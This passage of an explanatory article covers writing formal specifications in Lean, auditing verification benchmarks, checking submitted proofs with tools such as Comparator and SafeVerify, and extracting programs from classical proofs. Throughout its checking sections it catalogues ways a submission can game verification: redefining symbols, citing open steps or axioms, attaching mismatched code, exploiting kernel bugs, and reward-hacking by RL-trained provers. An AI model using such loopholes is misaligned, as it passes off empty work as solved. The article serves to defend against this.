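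Much of the gap between the last two measures comes from flawed references, but some comes from English descriptions with more than one reasonable reading. For example, one task is to check for dates of the form mm-dd-yyyy, but its description leaves unclear whether a single-digit month is allowed. Sosso and colleagues asked Claude to write a specification for every reasonable reading of 105 descriptions, with at most four each. The 290 resulting specifications matched only 11 of the 105 references, but most of those references were flawed. Claude matched 9 of the 24 sound ones.

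Equivalence with a reference can also be vacuous. If no program can meet either specification, both accept the same set of programs, namely none, so they are equivalent under CLEVER's theorem. Two of Claude's accepted proofs were of this kind. Sosso and colleagues suggest requiring, for each specification, a program that provably meets it, which would rule out such cases.

The *VERINA* benchmark (2025) covers writing specifications, programs and proofs, separately and together, while *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) supplies the specification and requires a program with a proof.

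| Benchmark | Languages | How it judges a solver's specification |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVER | Lean | The solver must prove it equivalent to a reference |
| Verina | Lean | An AI prover compares it with a reference, and tests take over when the prover can't decide |
| Vericoding | Dafny, Verus and Lean | It doesn't ask for one |

Verina's paper criticised CLEVER for relying on a sound and complete reference, and the 80 flaws support this criticism, although Verina also compares specifications with references. Before the main audit, Sosso and colleagues gave several systems the programs and specifications from Verina and asked only for the proofs. Numina-Lean-Agent, which is built on Claude Code, proved 159 of the 183 entries with no known errors, and the systems found 6 faulty entries. The vericoding benchmark is still in use. For example, it is the main broad test in *Automating Formal Verification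 with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026). Because the benchmark supplies the specifications, a high score shows that a solver can meet them, but not that they were the right ones.

### Looking for the cheapest solution

The sorting example suggests a procedure that a requester can follow before giving a condition to a solver:

1. Write down at least one object that you would be glad to receive, and prove that it meets the condition. If the problem is open, do this for an easier case with a known answer. This step exposes conditions that nothing can meet.
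2. List degenerate objects and test each one. Good candidates are 0, 1, the empty list, the input itself, a function that always returns the same value, and cases where two variables are equal.
3. Give a solver the formal condition without the English description, and ask for the easiest object that meets it. In a separate run, ask for a proof that no object does.
4. Look at the result. If you wouldn't accept it, work out what is wrong with it and add a clause that excludes everything with the same fault.
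5. Check that the objects from the first step still pass, and go back to the second step.

The second step would have revealed two unwanted solutions, N as a factor of N and a = b = n in Problem 728. This step takes almost no effort because Lean can test most small objects by calculation.

In the third step, the solver has to try to do as little as possible to satisfy the condition. When the agents in the CLEVER audit instead wrote programs and proved them correct in the ordinary way, they reported only about half of the flawed references. Claude completed its proof for 13 of the 17 references flawed for being too weak, but for only 21 of the other 64. A weak condition makes an honest solver's proof easier, so completing the proof doesn't reveal the weakness.

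Automatic tests catch only some flawed conditions. Sosso and colleagues report that *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) used such tests on CLEVER and flagged 18 specifications, 16 of them because they demanded too little of the output. Most of the 80 flaws were found when an agent wrote its own specification and tried to prove it equivalent to the reference. A requester can do the same by having a second person or model write the condition from the English description alone. If the two conditions differ, a solver can look for an object that meets only one of them, and the requester can decide whether to accept it.

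The fourth step works best when the new clause describes a whole class of bad objects. Someone who bans only the empty list will next receive [0]. But a broad clause can also exclude good objects, so the fifth step returns to the first. If the sorting condition had used < instead of ≤, the output would have had to be strictly increasing, and no program could have sorted [1, 1].

Sometimes the requester can prove that there are no more bad objects to find. For sorting numbers, one can prove in Lean that at most one output meets the condition for each input. If the correct output meets it, no wrong one does. A few examples worked out by hand will usually show whether the condition describes sorting or something else. Most tasks accept many different objects, so no such proof is available.

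If a solver finds no objectionable solution in those tasks, we know only that it couldn't find one in the time it had. A stronger solver may find an easier solution that nobody wants. Each new clause is also a formal statement, so it can contain any of the six kinds of error. The requester also has to recognise a bad object. That is easy with an empty list, but someone who asked for people sorted by age may not notice that the program has rearranged people of the same age in a long, correctly sorted list.

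The procedure also cannot determine what someone else meant. Bloom had the short proof for the easier wording of Problem 124, but he could only guess whether Erdős had meant to ask that question. If Erdős had been able to run a solver on that wording, he would have seen from the short proof that the question was easy, and he could have said whether it was the one he wanted to ask.

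## Checking a submitted solution

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers that an AI model had written, many of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post, explains how much one can conclude from such code. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes, the post notes that for about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194 is about a conjecture in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who knew only that the code compiled might have thought Lean had checked the main result.

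A requester who receives a solution should check the following, in this order:

1. The theorem in the submission is the one the requester set.
2. The proof leaves no step open.
3. The proof uses only permitted axioms.
4. The object is computable, if the specification requires that.
5. The answer is admissible.
6. The object runs within the budget.
7. A person has read the answer and would accept it.

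The order matters because the later tests rely on the earlier ones. Timing `factor` is pointless if the submission has changed what counts as a factor. The order also means that the person spends time only on solutions that have passed all the other tests.

The requester shouldn't open the file in an editor first, because that can compile it, and Lean code can run other programs while it compiles. Lean's reference manual distinguishes honest submissions, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead, and it classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This precaution is sensible even if the solver has no intentions, since training may have rewarded it for anything that passed a test.

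### Comparing the submission with the task

A submission can contain the text of the expected theorem and still prove a different one. For example, it could make the plus sign mean multiplication, and Lean would then correctly accept a proof of "1 + 0 = 0". Jason Rute pointed out in May 2025 that an ordinary build doesn't detect this change, and neither does the axiom report or lean4checker, a tool that reruns the stored proofs through Lean's kernel.

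The remedy is a challenge file, which contains the definitions and the theorem with gaps for the solver to fill, and which the requester keeps. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, argued that many open problems should have one, so that everybody works towards the same formal statement. The challenge file for the factor task is short:

```lean
-- Challenge.lean
def P (n : Nat) : Prop := 1 < n ∧ n < 91 ∧ n ∣ 91
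def factor : Nat := sorry
theorem factor_ok : P factor := sorry
```

The solver returns a file with the same definitions and theorem, but with the gaps filled. The organisation that develops Lean has written a tool, *Comparator*, to compare the two. Its settings for this task would be:

```json
{
  "challenge_module": "Challenge",
  "solution_module": "Solution",
  "theorem_names": ["factor_ok"],
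  "definition_names": ["factor"],
  "permitted_axioms": ["propext", "Quot.sound", "Classical.choice"],
  "enable_nanoda": true
}
```

Comparator builds both files in a sandbox, which limits what their code can do to the computer. It then checks that the theorem has the same statement in both files, and that everything the statement refers to has the same definition. It also checks the axioms and runs the whole solution through Lean's kernel. The last setting adds a check with nanoda, an independently written kernel. The requester has to do all this before compiling the submission in any other way, because the submission could otherwise alter the challenge file. As a further precaution, Lean's public leaderboard for AI provers copies only the solver's files into a fresh copy of the task, so changes to other files have no effect.

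When the gap to be filled is a definition, such as `factor`, Comparator checks the name, the type and the axioms, but it can't check whether the answer is informative. According to its documentation, a solver asked whether the Riemann hypothesis is true could give the hypothesis itself as the answer, so another verifier, possibly a person, should check every solution that fills such a gap. Comparator also doesn't guarantee that the definition is computable, so a solver could fill `factor` using the choice axiom.

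*SafeVerify*, by a developer known as GasStationManager, is an older tool for the same job. It takes compiled versions of the challenge and the submission, and checks that every definition and theorem in the challenge appears in the submission with the same name and type. It permits only the three standard axioms and rejects functions marked `partial` or `unsafe`, which might never stop. The user has to compile the submission first, which requires a sandbox if the submission is untrusted.

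SafeVerify can be too permissive if the requester writes the challenge carelessly. It lets the solver change definitions that depend on a gap, but no others. So if the condition mentions `factor`, the solver can replace the condition. The condition P in the challenge file is safe because it takes any number n as input and doesn't mention `factor`.

A challenge file is most convincing when someone wrote it before there was a solution. According to *Formal Conjectures*, OpenAI used the collection's existing statement when it proved that solutions of the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI changed only the imports, labels and notation. Even these changes call for a comparison with the original, because new notation can change a statement's meaning.

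All of these tools rely on the kernel, which occasionally has bugs. In July 2026, Lean fixed a kernel bug that could get a false theorem past Comparator (Lean, 2026). Nanoda had a different bug, and a single submission could exploit both. *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* quotes the developers' account of publishing a fix within an hour of the report. A requester who keeps the challenge, the submission and a record of the versions used can repeat the check after any such fix.

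### Reading the axiom report

The command `#print axioms factor_ok` lists every axiom the proof depends on, including those used by the lemmas it cites. Comparator checks these axioms automatically, but the list helps explain why a submission failed.

| Entry in the report | Meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| None, or only `propext`, `Quot.sound` and `Classical.choice` | The proof needs at most Lean's standard axioms | Continue |
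| `sorryAx` | A step is open in the proof or in something it cites | Reject |
| `Lean.trustCompiler` | Lean ran compiled code and trusted the result | Reject, or have an expert review it |
| Any other axiom | The submission adds an assumption | Reject, unless the task allows it |

Lean's editor puts a blue double tick next to a theorem once Lean accepts its proof, even if that proof cites an unfinished lemma. The report still lists `sorryAx` in that case, because it includes the axioms used by cited lemmas. The build also has to include the file that contains the theorem, as the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* points out.

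Compiled code has its own entry because using it requires trusting much more software. Lean can do a long calculation quickly by compiling and running it, but the proof then depends on the whole compiler as well as the small kernel. Checkers such as Comparator can't repeat the calculation because they have no access to the compiler.

The report doesn't show where a proof or definition uses an axiom. Lean's *Axioms* gives the example of a function that takes a number k and returns k if it is odd and k + 1 if it isn't, together with a proof that the result is odd. The report for this function lists all three standard axioms, including choice, but the function still runs, returning 5 for both 4 and 5, because only the proof uses the axioms. If a solver instead proved that a suitable odd number exists and used the choice axiom to obtain it, the report would also list choice, but the function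 couldn't be run.

Asking for the object and the proof separately lets the requester run `#print axioms factor` on the object alone. If the output doesn't list the axiom of choice, the object doesn't depend on it. An object that does depend on choice may still be computable, because a program may need the axiom only to prove that it stops, as Lean's own function for the smallest factor does. In that case, the requester has to check whether the object compiles.

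### Running the object

After the comparison, the requester can test the object from a second file, still inside a sandbox and under a time limit:

```lean
-- Check.lean
import Solution

#eval factor                          -- suppose this prints 7
example : P 7 := by unfold P; decide  -- check the printed number

set_option pp.explicit true in
#print factor                         -- show the answer in full
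```

The `#eval` line fails if the number itself comes from the choice axiom, but not if only a proof inside `factor` uses it. The time limit stops a search program that takes too long. The last command shows the arguments that Lean normally hides, so a circular answer can't be mistaken for a numeral. If the task has a symbol check, it belongs here too.

The line that checks 7 is useful even though the submission already contains a proof about `factor`. Lean allows a programmer to attach different code to a definition, usually to make it faster. `#eval` then runs the attached code, but the proof is about the definition, and nothing guarantees that the two agree. SafeVerify doesn't look for the keywords that attach code (`implemented_by` and `extern`), according to its documentation, which suggests searching the source text for them. If the condition is decidable and checking it doesn't take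 too much computation, it is simpler to check the printed object directly, as here. When the object is a function, the requester can't print all its outputs, so the search for keywords is necessary.

Even a genuine proof doesn't cover everything that happens when a program runs. kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* describes April 2026 tests of lean-zip, a compression program with correctness proofs in Lean. A malformed 156-byte archive triggered a memory error in Lean's file-reading code. The tests also found a fault in lean-zip's own archive reader, which used a size stated in the archive without checking it. A requester who plans to run a program on files from strangers should test it on bad input as well as check its proof.

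### Faults in five benchmarks

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, examined five collections of Lean problems that researchers use to score AI provers: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. They ran automatic checkers on 13 released versions, containing 10,318 statements in total, and got 4,833 findings. Most are only warnings. For example, Lean defines any number divided by 0 as 0, so the checkers flag a division unless they can prove that the divisor isn't 0. Many flagged statements turn out to be fine.

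In 398 cases the checkers certified a fault mechanically by finding, for example, values that refute the theorem, contradictory assumptions, or an axiom that shouldn't be there. Neither total is an error rate, because the 13 versions overlap, and seven of them are versions of miniF2F. Half of the 398 also seem to be axioms in a single collection, ProverBench.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues also survey ways a benchmark can accept a proof it should reject. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a bug in a search command could make Lean finish without an error even though it had never added the theorem. At least three of the proofs published for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an AI prover, relied on this bug. A participant in the discussion that Rute started notes that the axiom report would have caught it.

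Other failures come from the benchmark's own files. If a file declares the claim as an axiom, a solver can cite that axiom as its proof. An unfinished theorem marked `sorry` has the same effect, because Lean lets later proofs cite it. The axiom report shows both. To prevent this, Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend stating open problems with the keyword `proof_wanted`. Lean then checks that the statement is well-formed but doesn't let later proofs cite it. They expect provers trained by reinforcement learning to find any loophole that increases their reward.

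Faulty statements can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that were impossible to prove as written, so DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B had solved none of them. After the corrections, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved 3 and Kimina-Prover-8B solved 2. The original statements had therefore made both provers look slightly worse than they were. In ProofNet, the most important errors had made statements too easy, and the provers' success rates fell when people repaired them. A benchmark with both kinds of error can produce a plausible overall score even though many of its individual results are wrong.

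### Accepting empty solutions and rejecting good ones

The table shows how far each kind of bad submission can get. "Comparison" means comparing the statement with the challenge file.

| What the submission does | Tests it can pass | Test that stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Proves a different theorem | Build, axiom report | Comparison |
| Changes the meaning of a symbol in the statement | Build, axiom report | Comparison |
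| Leaves a step open or adds an axiom | Comparison | Axiom report |
| Takes the object from the choice axiom | Comparison, axiom report | Compiling the object |
| Restates the question as a slow search | Comparison, axiom report, compiling | Symbol check or time limit |
| Uses allowed symbols in a formula too slow to evaluate | Comparison, axiom report, compiling, symbol check | Time limit |
| Runs code that differs from the definition in the proof | Comparison, axiom report, compiling, time limit | Checking the printed object |
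| Delivers an unwanted object that meets the condition | All automatic tests | A person |
| Exploits contradictory assumptions in the task | All automatic tests | A person |

Strict tests also reject solutions that the requester would have welcomed. In July 2025 the company Harmonic published proofs of International Mathematical Olympiad problems in which some steps relied on compiled code. According to a summary in the discussion that Rute started, Kim Morrison reviewed those steps by hand and concluded that they were fine, if "a bit scary". A rule that permits only the three standard axioms would have rejected these proofs. The tools can also fail on a valid file. Gross (2025) reported an internal error in *comparator* when a very small test file used `Quot.sound`, one of the standard axioms.

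The tests for the right theorem, open steps and axioms show whether the solver has proved what the requester asked. A submission that fails one of them needs repair, however good its answer looks, though the requester may still decide to trust compiled code after a review like Morrison's. The symbol list, the time limit and the requirement that the object compile only approximate what the requester can use. For instance, a list that allows only numerals rejects 5 · 49, and a computability requirement rejects A⁻¹b for real matrices. If a submission fails only one of these tests, someone should look at the answer before discarding it.

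The harm done by rejecting a good solution depends on what happens next. A solver that learns which test it failed can often fix the problem in minutes, for example by writing 245 instead of 5 · 49, so strict tests do little harm when resubmission is possible. In a benchmark that allows one attempt, the rejection counts as a failure and makes the solver look weaker than it is. In reinforcement learning, the requester should lean towards strict tests, because rejecting a good solution loses only one training example, while accepting an empty one trains the solver to produce more like it.

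### What the person has to judge

*Formal Conjectures* states that Lean "cannot judge whether the answer itself is mathematically meaningful". A person inspects every submitted proof of an open conjecture from the collection to see whether it settles the intended problem, even if the kernel, SafeVerify and Comparator have all accepted the proof.

When the task is only to prove a claim that people have already reviewed, the person checking the solution has little left to do. Lean's leaderboard accepts any solution that passes Comparator, and doesn't require the code to be readable or reusable. But if the requester wants an object, someone has to decide whether it is useful. That person rarely has to read the whole proof, but does need to see the answer, printed in full, and the original request in ordinary language. A reader can approve 7 as a factor of 91 at a glance, but may have to think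 about whether a formula for a sequence is simpler than the rule that defined it.

The proof is worth reading if it is much shorter than expected. An earlier version of CombiBench included an Olympiad problem about an infinite repeating word whose shortest period is N. The Lean version expressed "shortest" by assuming that no number below N is a period. But 0 is below N, and in Lean 0 counts as a period of every word, since shifting a word by zero letters leaves it unchanged. The assumptions therefore contradicted each other. Ammanamanchi and colleagues print an AI-generated proof that derives this contradiction in a few lines and concludes that the theorem holds. The proof is valid and follows the challenge exactly, but a reader would notice that it never addresses the part of the problem about finding words.

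AI systems can help find such errors, though their warnings need checking. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave several models 92 problems, each with its Lean version, and asked about six kinds of error in each. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the known errors, but only 24% of its warnings were right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 87%, and 30% of its warnings were right. At these rates, a reviewer would have to dismiss two or three false alarms for every real error, and about one error in ten would produce no warning. Newer models may do better.

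## Recovering an object from a proof that only shows existence

In the late 1960s Cordell Green wrote QA3, a program that answered questions by proving theorems. Suppose a user entered the facts that Smith is a man and that every man is an animal, then asked whether anything is an animal. An ordinary theorem prover would have reported only that the statement was provable, but QA3 returned "yes, y = Smith". *The Application of Theorem Proving to Question-Answering Systems* (Green, 1969) describes the change that made this possible as an extension to "a constructive proof procedure". For some questions, though, QA3 returned two names joined by "or".

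Green, in *Theorem-Proving by Resolution as a Basis for Question-Answering Systems*, gives an example. QA3 knows that Smith is at work or Jones is at work, and the user asks whether anyone is at work. Because QA3 proves things by contradiction, it starts by assuming that nobody is at work. It attaches a note to this assumption, ANSWER(x), which plays no part in the reasoning but keeps track of what the proof substitutes for x:

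1. x is not at work, or ANSWER(x). This is the assumption with its note.
2. Smith is at work, or Jones is at work. This is the known fact.
3. Jones is at work, or ANSWER(Smith). This follows from lines 1 and 2, with Smith for x.
4. ANSWER(Smith) or ANSWER(Jones). This follows from lines 1 and 3, with Jones for x.

Line 4 contains only notes, so without them it would be the contradiction that ends the proof. The answer contains two names because the proof used the assumption twice. If QA3 can also prove that Jones is not at work, it can shorten the answer to just Smith.

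An answer that contains "or" may be hard to act on. In another of Green's examples, one player stands at a or at b, and a second player, who can walk anywhere, wants to meet the first. QA3 proves that they can meet, and its plan is to walk to a or walk to b.

Sometimes the "or" means that the given facts don't settle the question. When course notes from Harvey Mudd College remove a clue from a logic puzzle, Otter, a later theorem prover, returns two complete solutions joined by "or". Putting the clue back fixes this. In the proof about √2^√2, the facts do settle which pair is right, but the proof doesn't use them, so the requester needs another theorem to choose.

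### A finite list of candidates

Green's method relies on a theorem that the French logician Jacques Herbrand published in 1930. Suppose the axioms are all general statements, with no "there is" in them, and the condition P(x) contains neither "for all" nor "there is". If classical logic proves from these axioms that some x meets the condition, then there is a finite list of expressions t₁, t₂, …, tₙ for which it also proves

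P(t₁) or P(t₂) or … or P(tₙ).

The expressions use only symbols from the axioms and the question (plus a constant, if there isn't one already). For the question about work, the list consists of Smith and Jones. For the irrational powers, it consists of the pairs (√2, √2) and (√2^√2, √2).

If P is decidable, the requester can test the candidates one by one until one passes. But the list can be far longer than the proof, because a proof can use a lemma many times without repeating its argument, and the list has to cover every use.

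An axiom that does contain "there is" causes another problem. In Green's example, QA3 is given the axiom that every person at work has a desk. To use this axiom, it introduces a function f, where f(z) stands for z's desk. If the user then asks whether every person y at work has a desk, QA3 answers "yes, x = f(y)". This answer is circular, because f means only "the desk of". QA3 could at least display the statement that led it to introduce f, so the user could find out what f meant.

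### Replacing the contradiction with the answer

Proofs about whole numbers also use induction, and then the number of candidates can depend on the input. In 1978 Harvey Friedman gave a simple way to deal with such proofs. It shows that:

> If R is decidable and classical arithmetic proves that for every x there is a y such that R(x, y), then constructive arithmetic proves it too.

Classical arithmetic here means the usual axioms for whole numbers, including induction, with classical logic. Constructive arithmetic has the same axioms without excluded middle. A constructive proof contains a method for computing y from x, so a classical proof of such a claim guarantees that a program for computing y from x exists. Strictly, R must be decidable by a program whose loops all have a limit on repetitions fixed before they start.

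A requester who has the classical proof can already find y by searching, as `Nat.find` does. But in *The Computational Content of Classical Arithmetic*, Avigad (2009) looks for algorithms "more informative than blind search". For example, the proof may contain a limit on how far the search has to go.

Friedman's argument has two stages. The first, which comes from work by Gödel and Gerhard Gentzen in the 1930s, rewrites "there is a y" as "it is not the case that every y fails", and "A or B" as "A and B do not both fail". This turns the classical proof into a constructive proof that the absence of a y leads to a contradiction. In the second stage, Friedman replaced "contradiction" throughout the proof with the goal, "there is a y such that R(x, y)". The proof remains valid because, apart from one rule that needs a small adjustment, its steps don't depend on what "contradiction" stands for.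 It now shows that if the goal implies itself, then the goal holds. Since every statement implies itself, the goal holds, and because the proof is constructive, it gives us the y.

Take any sequence of non-negative whole numbers f(0), f(1), f(2), … that a program can compute. The sequence can't fall at every step, so there is an n such that f(n) ≤ f(n + 1). A quick classical proof is that some term f(m) is the smallest, so the next term can't be smaller. This proof doesn't give a way to find m, and no program can find it for every sequence, because a smaller term might always come later.

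The table shows the argument before and after Friedman's replacement.

| Step | Aiming for a contradiction | Aiming for a solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assume that any n with f(n) ≤ f(n + 1) gives a contradiction | Any n with f(n) ≤ f(n + 1) gives a solution, namely n |
| 2 | Call m "lowest" if any j with f(j) < f(m) gives a contradiction | Call m "lowest" if any j with f(j) < f(m) gives a solution |
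| 3 | A lowest m gives a contradiction, by step 1 if f(m) ≤ f(m + 1) and by step 2 if not | A lowest m gives a solution, by step 1 if f(m) ≤ f(m + 1) and by step 2 if not |
| 4 | Every m gives a contradiction, because if every j with a smaller f(j) does, then m is lowest | Every m gives a solution, because if every j with a smaller f(j) does, then m is lowest |
| 5 | So 0 gives a contradiction, and the assumption in step 1 is false | So 0 gives a solution |

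The left column proves only that there cannot fail to be an n. The right column can be read as a program. Start with m = 0 and compare f(m) with f(m + 1). If the next term isn't smaller, return m. Otherwise, move on to m + 1. In Lean:

```lean
def findStep (f : Nat → Nat) (m : Nat) : Nat :=
  if h : f m ≤ f (m + 1) then m else findStep f (m + 1)
termination_by f m
decreasing_by omega
```

If the sequence begins 9, 7, 4, 6, 5, 8 and the program starts from m = 0, it returns 2, because f(2) = 4 and f(3) = 6. The last two lines of code show Lean that the program stops, because f(m) gets smaller at each step. Since f(m) can fall at most f(0) times, the answer is never greater than f(0). Someone who searched without the proof would know that the search ends, but would not have this bound.

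The number 4 would also have been a correct answer, since f(4) = 5 and f(5) = 8. Avigad points out that different extraction methods can produce different answers from the same classical proof. If the requester prefers one answer, the condition has to include that preference.

In *When Agda met Vampire*, Šinkarovs and Rawson (2026) use the same replacement to connect two existing systems. Agda is a constructive proof checker with little automation, and Vampire is a powerful classical prover that starts by assuming the goal is false. They restrict the connection to statements of the form "if these facts hold, then so does this one". For such statements, the only classical parts of Vampire's method are the preparation of the problem and that starting assumption. Their program replaces each contradiction with the goal, which gives a proof that Agda can check. The system automatically proved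 facts about complex numbers that had taken professional Agda developers two full days. These proofs contain no witness, because the system handles only statements, such as equations, whose proofs carry no further information.

### A claim that no program can fulfil

Friedman's result depends on R being decidable. Consider this claim:

> For every program there is a y such that, if the program halts at all, y records a halting run.

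Here y is a number that encodes a record of a run from the first step to the last. The claim is easy to prove with excluded middle. Let y be the record of the program's run if it halts, and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose we had a method for computing y from the program. We could then check with a finite calculation whether y records a halting run. If it doesn't, the program never halts, so the method would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. Asking for a finite list of candidates instead wouldn't help, since we could check every number on the list. *A functional interpretation for nonstandard arithmetic* (2011) uses this argument to show that no program can compute such lists.

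The condition on y isn't decidable because "if the program halts at all" refers to every possible record. Written out, the condition is that for every z, if z records a halting run of the program, then so does y. The whole claim therefore has the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z …". According to *Conservation theorems on semi-classical arithmetic* (2021), if we add excluded middle for statements like "this program halts" to constructive arithmetic, we can prove every claim of this form that classical arithmetic proves. Any theory between constructive and classical arithmetic that proves all these claims must also prove excluded middle for those statements.

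### Answering one challenge at a time

In the early 1950s Georg Kreisel found a weaker reading of such claims that a program can fulfil. To refute a proposed answer y, someone must produce a z that records a halting run when y does not. Let g be any rule that responds to each y with a challenge g(y). Kreisel's reading, called the no-counterexample interpretation, requires only that for each g there is a y that g(y) fails to refute.

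*Sequential algorithms and the computational content of classical proofs* (Powell, 2018) gives a program that needs only two candidates, 0 and g(0). The program first checks whether g(0) records a halting run.

- If it doesn't, the challenge to 0 has failed, and the program returns 0.
- If it does, the program returns g(0). This number records a halting run, so every challenge to it fails, including g(g(0)).

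The program never has to find out whether the given program halts. If it does halt, the information comes from the challenge.

This weaker answer is useful when a proof needs only some of the properties of an object that no program can find. The proof about falling sequences started from an m for which f(m) is the smallest term. In Kreisel's reading, we need an m such that f(m) ≤ f(g(m)) for a given rule g. We can try 0, then g(0), then g(g(0)) and so on. Whenever a candidate fails, the next one has a smaller value of f, so at most f(0) candidates can fail. The proof only compares f(m) with f(m + 1), so the rule it needs is g(m) = m + 1. The candidates are then 0, 1, 2 and so on, as in the program we got from Friedman's replacement.

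### How Gödel's interpretation combines lemmas

In a longer proof, it's harder to see which challenges a lemma has to meet. Gödel's Dialectica interpretation, named after the journal that published it in 1958, gives a way to work them out one logical step at a time. It rewrites each statement in the form "there is an x such that, for every y, A(x, y)", where A is decidable. We can think of x as a proposed solution and y as a challenge to it.

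Under the Brouwer–Heyting–Kolmogorov interpretation, a solution of "if A then B" is a method that turns any solution of A into a solution of B. Gödel's version also requires a second method, which, as Avigad explains, takes a challenge that defeats the solution of B and returns a challenge that defeats the solution of A.

For the falling sequences, A is "f has a smallest term" and B is "there is an n such that f(n) ≤ f(n + 1)". Given a solution m of A, we take n = m as the solution of B. If this n fails, f(m + 1) is smaller than f(m), so m + 1 is a challenge that defeats m as a solution of A. The proof of "if A then B" thus gives us the rule g(m) = m + 1, without our having to notice how the argument uses the smallest term. With this rule, a program that answers challenges to A can give us a solution of B.

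Kreisel's and Gödel's methods work for every proof in classical arithmetic. The programs they produce always stop, though they may use functions that take other functions as inputs.

### Getting numbers out of proofs

The mathematician Ulrich Kohlenbach has used these methods since the early 1990s to extract explicit bounds from ordinary mathematical proofs, which is called proof mining. *On the Computational Content of Moduli of Regularity and their Logical Strength* (2026) cites one of his earliest examples, from 1993. He took a proof that a function has only one best approximation by polynomials of a given degree, and extracted bounds that the proof didn't state.

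Convergence proofs often show that a number exists without giving a way to compute it. Suppose a sequence starts at 1, never rises and never goes below 0. It must converge, so at some point its terms stop varying by more than 0.1. No program can find this point for every such sequence. For example, let the nth term be 1 if a given program is still running after n steps, and 0 if it has stopped. If we knew where this sequence stops varying, we could run the program for that many steps and find out whether it ever halts.

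Kreisel's reading gives us a bound we can compute. Suppose we only need the terms to vary by at most 0.1 over 1,000 steps. Divide the first 10,000 steps into ten blocks of 1,000. If the sequence fell by more than 0.1 in every block, it would fall by more than 1 in total, which is impossible. So the terms vary by at most 0.1 in at least one block, which starts no later than step 9,000. The bound of 9,000 holds for every sequence of this kind. Terence Tao named this property metastability. According to *Logical Metatheorems for Abstract Spaces axiomatized in Positive Bounded Logic II* (2026), Kohlenbach had computed bounds of this type before the term existed, and general theorems guarantee that one can extract them from large classes of proofs.

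A recent example concerns self-avoiding walks, which are paths on a grid that never visit the same point twice. Hugo Duminil-Copin and Alan Hammond proved that a typical walk of n steps gets no further from its starting point than a fraction of n that shrinks to 0 as n grows. Their proof didn't show how fast the fraction shrinks, so it gave no usable bound on how far a typical walk of a million steps gets.

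Part of that proof shows by contradiction that certain random pieces of a walk have infinite average length. In *Quantitative sub-ballisticity of self-avoiding walk on $\mathbb{Z}^d$*, Arikök, Panagiotis and colleagues (2026) divided a modified version of this argument into two constructive halves. The first shows that if the average were finite, a path made of these pieces would have a positive probability of staying inside a certain cone forever. The second shows that, under the same assumption, this probability would be 0.

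The Dialectica interpretation turns both halves into statements with numbers. Suppose the average is at most v when we count pieces longer than some limit as 0. The argument then goes as follows:

1. The first half gives a number δ such that a path made of any number of pieces stays in the cone with probability at least δ, provided the limit is high enough for that number of pieces.
2. For this δ, the second half gives a number N such that a path of N pieces stays in the cone with probability below δ, again if the limit is high enough.
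3. Choose a limit that is high enough for both halves when the path has N pieces. The two conclusions contradict each other, so with this limit the average must be greater than v.

The limit in the third step is an explicit function of v that grows like an exponential of an exponential. It replaces the bare claim that the average is infinite. From it, Arikök and colleagues show that a long walk of n steps very probably stays within a distance of

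n / exp(c log* n)

from its starting point, where c is a constant that one can write down explicitly. Here log* n is the number of times we have to take the logarithm before the result is at most 1. This grows extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, log* of 2^65536, a number with almost 20,000 digits, is only 5. The bound is therefore of little use for estimating how far a real polymer spreads, but it is the first explicit one for ordinary square and cubic grids. On the hexagonal grid, which has a helpful special structure, an earlier bound was proportional to n/log n, and in October 2026 OpenAI reported an improvement to about n^(3/4).

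Logic alone would have given a much worse bound. An earlier version of the argument translated the original proof's use of the law of large numbers, and its bound was a tower of exponentials. Arikök and colleagues removed the tower by finding an ordinary mathematical argument that avoids the law. So a requester who wants a good bound should ask the solver to simplify the proof as well as extract a number from it.

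### Programs that come out of proof checkers

Rocq and Minlog can automatically turn a suitable proof into a program. In Rocq, the requester asks for a member of the type `{n | P n}`, which corresponds to Lean's paired target. The solver can build this member as it would build a proof. Rocq's `Extraction` command then translates the data part into a language such as OCaml or Haskell and leaves out everything that serves only as proof. An ordinary "there exists" theorem in Rocq gives no program, just as in Lean.

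Classical reasoning can block extraction. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) notes that one cannot directly run a classical proof in Rocq or extract a program from it. Some Rocq projects use classical axioms anyway. *A Rocq Formalization of Simplicial Lagrange Finite Elements* (2026) assumes an axiom that serves the same purpose as Lean's choice axiom, because avoiding classical axioms can make the statements needlessly complicated. An extracted program would be missing code wherever it relied on that axiom.

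Minlog, which Helmut Schwichtenberg and others developed in Munich, can take a classical proof that an object exists, apply a refined form of Friedman's translation and extract a program from the result.

These programs can be very large and hard to understand, because their structure follows every small logical step of the proof. Powell reports that one of the first programs extracted from a proof of Higman's lemma took up 12 megabytes. The lemma states that in any infinite sequence of words over a finite alphabet, we can get one of the words from a later one by deleting letters. For example, in a sequence that begins "abc, ca, bab, cbba", we can get "ca" from "cbba". With a one-letter alphabet, only the lengths of the words matter, and the lemma follows from the claim about falling sequences.

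But a search program that compares each new word with all the earlier ones would fit in a few lines, and the lemma guarantees that it stops. For a decidable condition, then, extraction is worth the trouble mainly if it gives a bound or a faster method than search. Later work has made extracted programs more efficient. A program extracted using Gödel's interpretation may have to work out which of several challenges is the right one, and repeat this at every step of a recursion. *Dialectica Interpretation with Marked Counterexamples* (Trifonov, 2011) shows how the program can sometimes mark the right challenge and reuse it.

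### What can be saved from a Lean proof

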